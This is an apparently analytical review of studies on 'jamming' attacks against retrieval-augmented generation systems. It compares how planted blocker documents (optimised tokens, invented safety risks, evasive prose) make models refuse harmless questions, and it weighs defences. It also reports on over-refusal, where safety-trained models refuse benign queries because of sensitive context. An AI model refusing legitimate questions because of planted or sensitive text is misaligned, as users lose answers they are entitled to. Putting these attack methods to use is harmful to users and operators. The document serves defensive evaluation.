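Shafran and colleagues count a query as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not afterwards. They use a version of GPT-4-Turbo to judge, yes or no, whether each reply answers the question. They instruct it to accept wrong answers and answers with a disclaimer about uncertainty, so an attack that only replaced right answers with wrong ones would score zero.

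Comparing each reply's embedding with that of the attacker's target refusal would be simpler but unreliable. It would count Llama-2-7b's refusal to answer the question about *Goliath* as an answer, because the reply's similarity was 0.34 to the target refusal and 0.78 to the clean answer. Across all replies, jammed and unjammed queries had overlapping scores on both similarities, and no weighted sum of the two scores reliably separated them.

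Searching for stock phrases misses many refusals too, because models word them in many ways. Shafran and colleagues search for one phrase, "I don't know", as a backup to the judge, because the system's standing instructions prescribe it. This catches refusals that the judge mistakes for answers, such as a reply that opened with "I don't know" and then named two singers who had performed the song. The search can't correct the opposite mistake, where the judge marks an answer as no answer. When asked for the greatest English composer of the Baroque period, one system answered "Bach", and the judge marked this as no answer, presumably because Bach was German.

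When the researchers checked over a hundred replies by hand, they agreed with the judge on more than 90%. Errors of this size matter most for weak attacks. Suppose a judge mistakes 5% of answers for refusals and 5% of refusals for answers. If the true jamming rate is p, the measured rate is

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)

A true success rate of 50% is still measured as 50%, but an attack that never works appears to succeed 5% of the time. Many of the rates for blockers moved to another model are also about 5%.

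Li and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.2, against human review of a much larger sample: 17,300 replies to TabooRAG attacks, covering nine models, three question sets and five runs. The judge had mislabeled 49 answers as refusals (0.8% of answers) and 44 refusals as answers (0.4% of refusals). These errors nearly cancel out, so they barely change the overall success rate. The check did not cover replies to the rival attacks.

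Judges agree less when they have to grade usefulness. On one set of DEJA replies, the soft-failure rate varied from 81% to 91% depending on the judge.

### Which questions count

Most studies leave out questions that the system fails to answer without an attack, since an attacker has no reason to block them. For MutedRAG, Suo and colleagues started with 7,405 HotpotQA questions and dropped the 3,173 (42.8%) that the clean system had refused. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, the attack blocked 4,006 of the remaining 4,232. One could report this result in several ways:

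- The attack blocked 94.7% of the questions that the system could answer.
- The system refused 96.9% of all questions under attack, assuming that it still refused the ones it had refused before.
- The attack cost the system its answer to 54.1% of all questions.

Suo and colleagues report the first figure, which isolates the attack's effect. The last is closer to what an operator loses.

The choice can also change which question set looks most vulnerable. Li and colleagues used 200 questions from each set, so their percentages can be converted into the number of questions GPT-5.2 answered before the attack. The table uses those numbers to estimate how many answers TabooRAG removed.

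| Question set | Answered without attack | Success rate | Rate with all 200 included | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 108 | 76.3% | 87.0% | 82 |
| MS-MARCO | 153 | 68.5% | 76.5% | 105 |
| HotpotQA | 65 | 94.5% | 98.5% | 61 |

Jamming has the highest success rate on HotpotQA but removes the fewest answers there, because GPT-5.2 answered only a third of the questions before the attack. The success rate is lowest on MS-MARCO, where jamming removes the most answers.

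Dropping the questions a system fails to answer in one clean run does not remove all chance failures. If the system answers certain borderline questions half the time, about half of them will remain after that run, and the system will fail on about half of those the next time, even with no jamming document planted.

### Whether the document reached the generator

An attack can fail because the retriever never selects the planted document or because the generator ignores it. If only retrieved documents cause refusals, then

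success rate = retrieval rate × success rate when retrieved

Suo and colleagues report the share of queries blocked, both among all target queries and among only those for which the retriever returned a planted text. On MS-MARCO with GPT-3.5, for example, these rates were 28% and 64% for the white-box version of MutedRAG.

Li and colleagues report retrieval success and overall success for GPT-5.2. The last column of this table, which covers Natural Questions, is overall success divided by retrieval success. The table omits PoisonedRAG, whose retrieval figure may not be comparable because the attack plants five documents per query.

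| Attack | Retrieved | Blocked, of all targets | Blocked when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabooRAG | 82.4% | 76.3% | 93% |
| Safety warning | 36.1% | 25.0% | 69% |
| AuthChain | 77.8% | 26.1% | 34% |
| Optimised blocker | 96.3% | 21.5% | 22% |
| MutedRAG | 94.4% | 5.6% | 6% |

The safety warning and the optimised blocker have similar overall rates. The retriever nearly always selected the optimised blocker, but GPT-5.2 usually answered anyway. The retriever seldom selected the safety warning, but when it did, GPT-5.2 usually didn't answer. If the warning had been retrieved as often as the optimised blocker and had still blocked 69% of the questions it was retrieved for, it would have blocked about 67% of all questions, not far below TabooRAG's rate. This estimate is rough, because the questions for which the retriever selected the warning may have been unusually easy to block.

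Retrieval also explains much of the difference between the warning's overall blocking rates, which were 8.5% on MS-MARCO and 87.7% on HotpotQA. The retriever selected the warning for 16% of MS-MARCO queries and all HotpotQA queries. Among the queries for which it was retrieved, the warning blocked 52% on MS-MARCO and 88% on HotpotQA, a much smaller gap.

The division is valid here because Li and colleagues count a success only if the retriever returned the planted document. It would not work for DEJA, because in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests 82% of replies failed but only 69% had the planted document in the top five.

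### Refusals, evasions and delays

The same reply can count as a successful attack when measured by soft-failure rate but not when measured by refusal rate. In the DEJA example about *The Great Outdoors*, the system named the right lake and then hedged. Zhang and colleagues' judge scored this as a soft failure on the Answer Utility Score. Shafran and colleagues instruct their judge to accept an answer that comes with doubts, so it would probably count this reply as an answer. DEJA's rates of 80% and above are therefore not evidence that it is stronger than TabooRAG.

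A soft-failure rate also excludes refusals. With Contriever as the retriever, Zhang and colleagues' injected instruction left Llama-2-7B with no useful answers on HotpotQA. The attack's soft-failure rate was still only 7%, compared with 85% for DEJA, because the other 93% of replies were hard failures. Separate soft- and hard-failure rates are still useful for judging how likely a user is to notice the attack.

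Token use has no natural threshold for a successful attack, since a reply can be correct and still take 20 times the usual computation. A researcher could compare all three kinds of attack on one scale by setting a time limit and counting the questions that get a usable answer within it. The count would depend on the limit, so it would make sense to report results for several limits.

### Small samples and repeated runs

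Li and colleagues ran every attack five times. TabooRAG's success rate had a standard deviation of about two percentage points between runs, averaged over all models and question sets. The optimised blocker's success rate varied more, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, probably because its search picks positions and tokens at random. The success rates of MutedRAG and the safety warning did not vary, because the researchers planted the same texts each time.

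The variation between the five runs greatly understates the uncertainty in the success rates, because every run used the same 108 questions and a different sample might have been easier or harder to block. With that many questions, a success rate of 76.3% has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 83%. Comparisons between attacks are more precise, since every attack was tested on the same questions.

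After exclusions, each of Shafran and colleagues' main results covers between 49 and 93 questions. The 73% rate on Llama-3.1 is based on 49 questions and has a confidence interval of about 60% to 84%.

A sound test of a jamming attack would report:

- how many questions the clean system fails to answer, ideally over two separate runs
- how often the retriever selects the planted document, and how often the attack works when it does
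- whether the document affects other questions, including ones close to the target
- how many times the attacker queried the target system or edited the document
- how often people agree with the judge, on clean replies as well as attacked ones
- how much the result varies between runs, and the margin of error for the number of questions used

The effect on other questions is easy to underestimate. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, the retriever never returned a blocker for any question but its own. This suggests that unrelated questions are safe, but it is weak evidence about closely related ones. Zhang and colleagues say that one DEJA document often causes soft failures on three to five related queries, but their evidence comes from rewordings of the target question. In the hotel example, a review written to block a question about hot water might also block one about the boiler.

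### Are safer models easier to jam?

Shafran and colleagues argue that resistance to jamming is a safety property that existing benchmarks do not measure, and that models with higher safety scores tend to be easier to jam. Their explanation is that some benchmarks reward a model for avoiding harmful output, and the same caution makes it quick to refuse when a planted document makes a question look risky.

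In their main comparison, Shafran and colleagues set three models' vulnerability to jamming against their scores on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that covers toxicity, privacy, robustness to altered inputs and other measures. Llama-2-7b had the best overall and toxicity scores and was the easiest to jam. Vicuna-7b and Mistral had similar toxicity scores, and the researchers describe their resistance to jamming as comparable. With only three models, the safest would also be the easiest to jam one time in three even if the two rankings were unrelated.

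The models in DecodingTrust also don't exactly match those in the jamming experiments. DecodingTrust tested a version of Mistral that other developers fine-tuned, whereas the jamming experiments used Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. Shafran and colleagues left out the models with 13 billion parameters because DecodingTrust used compressed versions of them.

They also compare their results with other safety benchmarks and find no correlation, but some of the rankings they cite suggest that safer models are easier to jam. ALERT ranks Llama-2-7b as the safest, followed by Vicuna-7b and Mistral, and their average jamming rates fall in the same order (65%, 46% and 36%). SALAD-Bench covers all six models, if its Llama-3 can stand in for Llama-3.1. Its safety ranking has a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the jamming rates, where 1 means an identical order, but with six models it would need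 to be about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. SafetyBench, by contrast, places Llama-2-7b at or near the bottom. Overall, the evidence favours a link but is too weak to establish one, especially as three of the six models are Llamas from the same developer.

Comparing the types of refusal helps test whether safety training made Llama-2-7b easy to jam. If it did, the gap between this model and the others should be widest when the attacker aims for a safety refusal. The table shows the optimised blocker's success rates, averaged over both retrievers and both question sets.

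| Generator | Target refusal: insufficient information | Target refusal: safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 61% | 67% |
| Vicuna-7b | 46% | 48% |
| Mistral-7b | 40% | 36% |

Llama-2-7b was 31 percentage points easier to jam than Mistral when the blocker aimed for a safety refusal, and 21 points easier when it aimed for a refusal that claims insufficient information. Safety training might account for the extra ten points. The rest probably has another cause, although a blocker aimed at one kind of refusal can produce a different kind. Before the attack, Llama-2-7b left fewer Natural Questions queries unanswered than Mistral with either retriever, so a general reluctance to answer doesn't explain the gap.

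Shafran and colleagues report that transferred blockers worked better on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than on the 70-billion one, with average success rates of 4.5% and 1.8%. They suggest that the larger model may have stronger safety training. But a judge that disagrees with people on up to a tenth of replies can't reliably measure a gap that small.

On HotpotQA, MutedRAG blocked 95% of questions with Vicuna-7B, which SALAD-Bench ranks joint last for safety, and 79% with GPT-4. This is surprising because MutedRAG works by triggering the model's guardrails, so any link between strict guardrails and vulnerability to jamming should be clearest with this attack. Suo and colleagues suggest that models such as GPT-4 give more weight to the user's question than to the planted text. A model with strict guardrails can therefore still resist the attack if it can distinguish the planted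 harmful request from the user's own.

Over-refusal benchmarks may be more informative than general safety scores because they measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Li and colleagues cite OR-Bench as evidence that safety-trained models often refuse such requests because of sensitive words or topics. They also cite COVER, which is closer to jamming because the sensitive material is in the accompanying documents instead of the user's request. In its tests, material such as passages from religious texts could lead models to refuse harmless questions.

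Both benchmarks use fixed inputs, whereas a jamming attacker can keep rewriting a document until a model refuses. A model with a low over-refusal score may therefore still be vulnerable to jamming. A direct test would give copies of one base model different amounts of safety training, plant the same documents for each, and compare how many questions each copy stops answering.

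## Whether plentiful correct evidence defeats a blocker

In most jamming experiments, only one or two documents in the corpus answer each question, so a planted document has little to compete with. RAG Security Bench, a 2025 poisoning benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, also includes corpora where many documents answer each question correctly, and nearly all of its jamming attacks fail on them.

### How the benchmark adds correct texts

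The benchmark covers 13 attacks and seven defences on five question sets: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions. Seven attacks plant false answers, three are the blocker methods of Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, and three are the trigger attacks AgentPoison, BadRAG and Phantom. By default, Contriever retrieves five documents by cosine similarity and GPT-4o-mini writes the answer. Each type of attack has 100 target questions per set.

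Zhang and colleagues made two expanded versions of each set. They had GPT-4o-mini write texts supporting the correct answer to every target question, five per question in the medium version and 30 in the large one. They then put the question at the start of each text to raise its similarity score. On Natural Questions, this added 500 or 3,000 texts to a corpus of about 2.7 million.

Blockers also open with the user's exact words to get retrieved. In an ordinary corpus, a blocker is usually the only document that does this, but in the expanded sets it competes with at least five others that do.

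The attacker also plants several texts per question. Zhang and colleagues call the number M in their definitions, and their retrieval scores imply that it is five. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved texts that were planted with the share of planted texts that were retrieved. If a planted texts reach the top five, then

F1 = 2a / (5 + M)

Several attacks score 1.00, which is possible only if M = 5 and all five planted texts reach the prompt. With M = 5, the score simplifies to a/5, the share of retrieved texts that are planted.

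### The drop in success rates

The table shows the success rates of the three blocker methods on the original, medium and large versions of each set.

| Question set | Injected instruction | Model-written text | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 85%, 3%, 2% | 87%, 5%, 4% | 59%, 1%, 1% |
| HotpotQA | 100%, 0%, 0% | 95%, 10%, 3% | 69%, 0%, 0% |
| MS-MARCO | 68%, 0%, 0% | 62%, 1%, 0% | 35%, 2%, 0% |
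| BoolQ | 80%, 0%, 0% | 71%, 0%, 1% | 51%, 3%, 2% |
| SQuAD | 100%, 0%, 0% | 99%, 13%, 5% | 80%, 0%, 0% |

Some of the benchmark's original rates are higher than those in Shafran and colleagues' blocker-document study. Model-written texts blocked 87% of Natural Questions queries in the benchmark, compared with an average of 37% in the earlier study with the same retriever, probably mainly because the benchmark plants five texts instead of one. On average, 4.2 of the five retrieved texts were planted, so GPT-4o-mini often had no genuine evidence to answer from. This makes the test closer to flooding than to jamming with a single blocker. The other two methods scored only slightly above their averages in the earlier study (82% for the injected instruction and 53% for the optimised text). The comparison is rough because the generators also differ.

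The drop doesn't depend on the generator. Zhang and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions tests with ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. On the original set, the optimised text blocked between 29% and 64% of questions, depending on the model. On the medium version, none of the three methods blocked more than 6% on any model.

### Not retrieved, or retrieved and outweighed

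The correct texts could defeat a blocker by pushing it out of the top five or by outweighing it in the prompt.

For the optimised text, the retrieval score on Natural Questions fell from 0.76 to 0.08, or from 3.8 planted texts per prompt to 0.4, which suggests that the correct texts mostly pushed it out. This average doesn't show how many questions had at least one planted text in the prompt, but we can work that out from the benchmark's tests of detection filters. On these sets, the filters missed every planted text from the three methods, and a question with no planted text in its top five seems to count as having no misses. If so, the average miss rate is the share of questions with at least one planted text in the top five.

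| Attack | Original: reached | Original: blocked | Medium: reached | Medium: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 85% | 85% | 14% | 3% |
| Model-written text | 95% | 87% | 58% | 5% |
| Optimised text | 81% | 59% | 16% | 1% |

On the original set, the optimised text blocked 59 of every 81 questions it reached, or 73%. At that rate it would have blocked about 12% of questions on the medium version:

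0.16 × 0.73 ≈ 0.12

It blocked 1%. Lost retrieval therefore accounts for about 47 of the 58 percentage points, and the rest comes from a weaker effect on the generator.

By contrast, most of the model-written text's loss came after retrieval. It was still retrieved for 58% of the questions, and at its original success rate it would have blocked 53% of all questions, but it blocked only 5%. The gap between retrieval and blocking was wider on two other medium sets. Model-written texts were retrieved for 80% of the HotpotQA questions and 76% of the SQuAD questions but blocked only 10% and 13%. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini usually answered even though about half the texts in an affected prompt were planted.

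Correct evidence did not defeat every planted text. CorruptRAG-AK, one of the false-answer attacks, reached 71% of the Natural Questions queries on the medium version and produced its chosen answer for 50%. Its texts mention both the correct answer and the false one, whereas the model-written blockers only suggest that the answer is unknown. A blocker that directly addressed the competing evidence might also be harder to defeat.

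### A less complete collapse with other retrievers

The drop to 1% depends partly on the default retriever. The next table shows the optimised text's success rate on Natural Questions in four setups.

| Retriever | Original | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, cosine similarity | 59% | 1% | 1% |
| Contriever, dot product | 68% | 18% | 18% |
| Contriever trained on MS-MARCO | 67% | 13% | 11% |
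| ANCE | 64% | 17% | 10% |

Shafran and colleagues used the dot product with Contriever in their own tests. In that setup, the attack still blocked almost a fifth of the questions when the corpus contained 30 extra correct texts per question. Planted texts also made up 26% to 39% of the retrieved texts in the last three setups on the medium version, compared with 8% in the default setup.

The choice of similarity score matters even more for trigger attacks. With cosine similarity, AgentPoison blocked 99% of Natural Questions queries on the original set, BadRAG blocked 35% and Phantom blocked none. With the dot product, BadRAG's rate rose to 81% and Phantom's to 97%. None of the three attacks blocked more than 5% of queries on the medium version with either score.

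Even the 35% is uncertain evidence of blocking. With ANCE as the retriever, BadRAG and Phantom both appeared to block 35% of the original questions, although the retriever returned none of their planted texts. Zhang and colleagues note that adding a trigger to a question often made the clean system say "I don't know", which could explain much of the apparent blocking.

### Systems that branch, loop or hold a conversation

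More elaborate RAG systems might gather better evidence from the same corpus. Zhang and colleagues tested their planted texts, unchanged, on several of these systems. These are the success rates on the original Natural Questions set.

| System | What it does | Injected instruction | Model-written text | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Retrieves once, then answers | 85% | 87% | 59% |
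| SuRe (branching) | Drafts several answers and picks the best supported | 47% | 21% | 4% |
| Adaptive-RAG (conditional) | Decides whether the question needs retrieval | 85% | 87% | 64% |
| IRCoT (loop) | Retrieves again until the reply contains an answer | 85% | 87% | 62% |
| FLARE (loop) | Answers from memory and retrieves only when unsure | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| RQRAG (loop) | Splits the question into smaller ones | 2% | 11% | 0% |

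Searching again did not help IRCoT, perhaps because the new searches kept returning planted texts. FLARE avoided the attack mostly by answering from memory instead of retrieving texts. It answered 78% or 79% of the questions correctly under these attacks, compared with 99% for the standard system without an attack. Answering from memory would not work for a question about the hotel's hot water, which the model's training data does not cover.

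RQRAG's low attack success rates also overstate how well it held up. Under the three attacks, it answered only 48% to 59% of the questions correctly. Most of the rest got incorrect replies rather than refusals, which the success rate does not count. On the medium version of Natural Questions, none of the three methods blocked more than 5% of questions on any system in the table.

To test conversations, the researchers had a language model write a dialogue leading up to each target question. The user's last message refers back to earlier ones, as in "and is it reliable there?" The system rewrites this message as a complete question before searching, so the wording no longer matches the copy of the target question in the blocker. With GPT-4o-mini, the injected instruction blocked 47% of questions, the model-written text 21% and the optimised text 15%.

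Many of these refusals probably had nothing to do with the attack. In the same test, the trigger attacks BadRAG and Phantom each appeared to block 20% of questions, although the retriever returned none of their texts. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they appeared to block 69% and 73%, compared with 80% for the injected instruction. The trigger attacks used different questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the optimised text may have had no effect on GPT-4o-mini in conversation.

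### Adding documents around a blocker

Keeping the blocker in the prompt and adding genuine documents tests more directly whether evidence outweighs it. Increasing k, the number of documents retrieved, does roughly this when the blocker already ranks near the top. Shafran and colleagues tried four values of k with one optimised blocker per question, on about 40 Natural Questions queries per model.

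| Generator | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 72% | 39% | 38% | 26% |
| Llama-2-7b | 60% | 66% | 59% | 51% |

The extra documents helped Vicuna-7b a great deal, and most of the benefit came from the first two. Llama-2-7b's drop from 60% to 51% amounts to about four questions and could be due to chance. Shafran and colleagues warn that longer prompts can overflow a model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process. Some prompts overflowed even at k = 7, so the results for large k are less reliable.

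Retrieving more documents does not always add correct evidence. In the benchmark, most of the original Natural Questions queries had only one text in the clean top five that supported the answer. Lower-ranked texts are mostly irrelevant, and most of the benchmark's attacks on this set stayed highly effective at every k from 5 to 30. On the expanded sets, a larger k brought more planted texts into the prompt but did not make most attacks more successful, because it also brought in correct texts.

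TabooRAG, which surrounds the question with an invented risk, became more effective as Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10. DEJA, which causes evasive replies, also stayed effective at larger values. A larger k can help the attacker because the blocker reaches the prompt for more questions. For example, a blocker ranked seventh has no effect at k = 5 but enters the prompt at k = 10. TabooRAG's documents reached the top five for only 82% of the Natural Questions queries on GPT-5.2, so a larger k could bring them into more prompts. The optimised blockers already reached the top five for more than 97% of questions, so a larger k could do little except add other documents.

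Better retrieval had a similar effect. Li and colleagues tested a hybrid search, which adds keyword search to the standard retriever, and two rerankers. The table gives TabooRAG's results on Natural Questions with GPT-5.2. The last column is the blocked share divided by the retrieved share.

| Retrieval | Retrieved | Blocked | Blocked when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.4% | 76.3% | 93% |
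| Hybrid | 95.4% | 84.3% | 88% |
| Standard, BGE reranker | 85.2% | 77.8% | 91% |
| Standard, Qwen3 reranker | 98.1% | 89.8% | 92% |
| Hybrid, BGE reranker | 80.6% | 75.9% | 94% |
| Hybrid, Qwen3 reranker | 98.1% | 88.9% | 91% |

Once retrieved, the blocker worked about equally well in every setup. A stronger retriever may find better evidence, but it can also find the blocker more often, because the attacker wrote it to look relevant.

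Li and colleagues also inserted every document that the question set marks as correct into the prompt, and TabooRAG kept most of its effect. The attacker develops each document alongside two texts that contain direct evidence for an answer, so the attack is designed for conditions like these. However, Natural Questions and MS-MARCO usually mark only one document per question as correct, and HotpotQA marks two. The result shows that having the right document in the prompt is often not enough to defeat the attack, but not what would happen with four or five correct documents.

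The benchmark's expanded sets would test that, but Li and colleagues did not use them. TabooRAG's documents open with a paraphrase of the question, so they would probably rank below many texts that open with the question itself. Whether they would still work if retrieved is less clear. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored a vague claim that the answer was unknown when correct texts appeared beside it. But five texts that name a songwriter don't contradict an invented report that people are using her name to harass her, so that report might still block the answer.

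### Which real corpora have enough evidence

The expanded sets most resemble collections in which people have asked and answered the same question many times, such as help forums, FAQ pages, and web pages about popular facts. Many of these documents repeat the question in nearly the words a user would type, so they can compete with a blocker for the top places in the retrieval results.

Adding many ordinary documents does not have the same effect. In the hotel example, the planted review has a similarity of 0.93 and the closest genuine one has 0.86. Another thirty reviews scoring around 0.80 would not enter the prompt, and the planted review would stay in first place. At least five documents would have to score above 0.93 to push it out. The extra reviews would help only if they replaced weaker evidence in the other four places, but those four documents already agree.

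An operator who knows the questions in advance, such as a firm that uses RAG to fill in a standard questionnaire, could write the missing documents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding relevant content to a corpus makes a system more robust. But the benchmark's texts, five or thirty for each question, were written to support known correct answers, and an operator who has a verified answer could also store it and skip retrieval. For questions nobody anticipated, the corpus contains only what people happened to write.

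The original sets are closer to many private collections. A company may have one page on each policy, one contract with each supplier and one report on each incident. Removing duplicates can also leave a single copy of the only document with the answer.

Rarely documented subjects are the most exposed, because few correct documents compete with the blocker for a place in the prompt or contradict it once it gets there. The model is also unlikely to have learned the answer in training, so a system like FLARE can't fall back on the model's memory. Users have less reason to be suspicious, because a missing answer about an obscure subject is normal. Several likely motives for jamming involve subjects of this kind, such as one person's criminal record or a customer's complaint about one employee.

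## Defences and what they cost

If a corpus holds only one document on each subject, its operator cannot rely on other correct documents to outweigh a blocker. Other defences can act when a document enters the corpus, when the retriever ranks it, when the generator reads it, or when the system checks the reply. Each can also harm users who are not under attack, for example by rejecting an honest review or rewording a question badly.

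Li and colleagues tested six defences against TabooRAG, an attack whose documents surround a harmless question with an invented risk. The table shows how many questions the attack still blocked under each defence, counting only those GPT-5.2 could answer without the attack.

| Defence | Where it acts | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.3% | 68.5% | 94.5% |
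| Plausibility check | Admission | 75.0% | 64.7% | 92.3% |
| Fake-news classifier | Admission | 53.7% | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Query paraphrasing | Retrieval | 74.1% | 43.8% | 95.4% |
| Injection filter | After retrieval | 76.9% | 71.2% | 83.1% |
| Relevance filter | After retrieval | 71.3% | 66.7% | 78.5% |
| Refusal verification | Reply | 75.9% | 66.0% | 93.8% |

Two defences lowered the rate by more than 20 percentage points on one question set and by about one point or less on another. None of the six defences worked well on all three question sets.

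### Limits on who can add a document

An operator can accept documents only from known authors, or limit how often anyone may upload or edit them. Zhang and colleagues, who designed the DEJA attack to produce evasive replies, expect strong admission controls and checks on where a document came from to weaken it, but did not test this.

Edit limits mainly stop attacks that rely on trial and error. They would stop the search for an optimised blocker, which tries thousands of versions, but would only delay DEJA's search, which needs a few dozen at most. TabooRAG's attacker makes no edits because they have already tested the document on a private copy.

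Checking authors has greater drawbacks. A hotel site that accepts reviews only from the person who made the booking will turn away everyone else who stayed in the room, while the hotel's owner can still get a fake review posted by asking a friend to book a night. A company can't restrict its complaints archive to trusted authors, because customers write the complaints. *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of false-answer attacks, accordingly assumes that the operator does not control everything written to the corpus's sources.

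### Perplexity filters

Shafran and colleagues' optimised blockers contain strings of unrelated tokens, so a perplexity filter should detect them easily. The researchers used Llama-2-7b to score about 680 blockers and 250 clean documents from Natural Questions. The blockers' perplexity averaged 290.6, compared with 15.9 for the clean documents.

Their summary figure seems to contradict this. They report an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.05. For a perplexity filter, the AUC is normally the probability that a randomly chosen planted document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A useless filter has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1, so 0.05 would mean that the blockers nearly always had the lower perplexity. The averages rule that out. The researchers evidently calculated the curve with the sign reversed, so the usual figure is

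1 − 0.05 = 0.95

which means that the filter separates the two groups very well.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on DEJA's documents, which a language model writes in ordinary prose. The AUCs below all use the usual sign convention.

| Planted documents | Mean perplexity, clean | Mean perplexity, planted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised blockers, Natural Questions | 15.9 | 290.6 | 0.95 |
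| DEJA, Natural Questions | 29.0 | 12.2 | 0.55 |
| DEJA, HotpotQA | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.76 |
| DEJA, FiQA | 20.1 | 11.4 | 0.20 |

On Natural Questions, the filter did little better than chance against DEJA. On FiQA, the planted documents usually had the lower perplexity, so a filter that rejects improbable text would remove genuine financial advice and keep the planted documents. Rejecting low-perplexity text instead would catch more of the planted documents, but also the most fluent genuine ones.

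Even optimised blockers can get past a perplexity filter if the operator sets the threshold too high. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, optimised blockers succeeded 63% of the time with such a filter and 59% without it. Some genuine web passages also have very high perplexity. In the DEJA test, the perplexity of clean passages from Natural Questions had a standard deviation of 101, so a threshold high enough to accept nearly all of them might also let many blockers through.

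### Injection and plausibility filters

An injection filter looks for commands rather than improbable text. Meta's small classifier, Prompt-Guard, stopped most of the fake safety warnings but few of TabooRAG's documents, which contain no commands.

When Li and colleagues used the filter to screen new uploads, TabooRAG still blocked 73.1% of questions on Natural Questions, 67.8% on MS-MARCO and 76.0% on HotpotQA. When they used it to screen retrieved passages instead, the rates rose to 76.9%, 71.2% and 83.1%. They suggest that filtering after retrieval can remove genuine evidence and leave the blocker in place. The upload test avoided this problem because they did not screen the existing corpus, so it doesn't show how many legitimate documents the filter would reject.

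A plausibility check asks whether a text looks fabricated. Li and colleagues gave a small language classifier two descriptions of each upload, one calling it a plausible web, wiki or forum document and the other calling it fabricated. They then calculated

plausibility = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the text supports the first and second descriptions. They set the cut-off so that about 95% of genuine passages would pass. On Natural Questions, 96.3% of TabooRAG's documents passed, so the check rejected genuine passages slightly more often than planted ones.

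The fake-news classifier used the same 95% rule and did better on two of the three question sets. Li and colleagues think it failed on MS-MARCO, which consists of everyday web searches, because the documents planted for those searches look less like news. By design, the classifier also rejects about one genuine document in 20. On a site with 2,000 honest reviews, it would reject about 100, and the operator would need people to check them or else lose them.

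### Rewording the question

A blocker often opens with a copy of the target question. If the system rewords the user's question before searching, the copy no longer matches exactly and the retriever may not return the blocker.

Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write five versions of each of 50 questions and tested the existing blockers on them. Jamming rates fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the model and the type of refusal. With Llama-2-7b and the refusal that claims insufficient information, the retriever still returned the blocker for 68% of the reworded questions. Starting from a jamming rate of 60% and a retrieval rate of about 97%, the change in retrieval alone would have left

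60% × 0.68 / 0.97 ≈ 42%

of the questions jammed. The measured rate was 10%. The optimised tokens therefore lost most of their effect on the generator as well, presumably because the search had tuned them to a prompt containing the original wording.

The attacker could tune a blocker on several wordings of a question at once. With five wordings, the average search would grow from 5,120 rounds to about 25,600. Shafran and colleagues left this attack for future research. They also point out that a product with a fixed list of questions will tend to produce predictable rewordings, so an attacker could prepare a blocker for each.

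When honest users' questions were reworded, an average of 10% across the six models lost an answer that the original wording had produced, and about 9% gained one. With Vicuna-13b, 14% lost an answer and 6% gained one. In one case, GPT-4-Turbo took a question about why people celebrate Holi and rewrote it in Hindi, and the system replied with an explanation of Passover. Each rewording also adds a model call before the search begins.

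Attacks written in ordinary prose survive rewording much better. DEJA's soft-failure rate fell from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions and by less on FiQA and HotpotQA. Rewording helped against TabooRAG only on MS-MARCO, where the retriever was already returning fewer of the planted documents. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, rewording helped little even against the optimised text, reducing the share of questions blocked from 59% to 55%. That benchmark plants five texts per question, which may have left too little genuine evidence in the prompt for the system to recover.

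An operator could paraphrase the documents instead. When Shafran and colleagues paraphrased the blockers, jamming fell below 10% in every case because this removed or replaced most of the optimised tokens. But the operator doesn't know which documents are blockers, so they would have to paraphrase the whole corpus, which is about 2.6 million documents for Natural Questions. Each paraphrase could also introduce errors.

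### Looking for the copied question

A filter can also look for the copied question directly. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) slid a window across each retrieved document and found the longest sequence of characters or words that the window and the user's question shared in the same order. They removed the document if the similarity was above 0.8. With this filter, three older attacks that copy the question succeeded less than 12% of the time on every model and question set. Accuracy without an attack changed little, because genuine documents seldom repeat a user's whole question.

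The attacks in that test plant false answers, but the filter runs before any documents reach the generator, so it should also catch blockers that copy the question. These include the optimised blocker, the black-box version of MutedRAG and the standard version of DEJA. The filter would be a poor choice for a help forum or an FAQ page, where genuine documents often open with the same question a user types.

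Attackers can evade this defence. TabooRAG already opens its documents with a paraphrase of the query instead of a copy, and DEJA's documents usually reached the top five even without the copied query.

### Better ranking and clustering

Hybrid search and reranking are meant to find better evidence, and any protection against jamming is a side effect. On Natural Questions, most of these retrieval changes put TabooRAG's documents into more prompts. Results on the other two question sets were more mixed.

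| Retrieval | MS-MARCO: retrieved | MS-MARCO: blocked | HotpotQA: retrieved | HotpotQA: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 68.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| Hybrid | 90.8% | 86.9% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Standard, BGE reranker | 57.5% | 54.9% | 96.9% | 70.8% |
| Standard, Qwen3 reranker | 66.7% | 64.7% | 98.5% | 75.4% |
| Hybrid, BGE reranker | 62.7% | 62.1% | 96.9% | 87.7% |
| Hybrid, Qwen3 reranker | 68.6% | 62.7% | 98.5% | 96.9% |

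On MS-MARCO, the BGE reranker helped by leaving the blocker out of more prompts. On HotpotQA, it almost never left the blocker out, but the attack still blocked far fewer questions. The reranker may have supplied better genuine documents or moved the blocker to a less influential position. Adding keyword search undid most of this gain. An operator can't easily predict which of these effects will be strongest in a new corpus.

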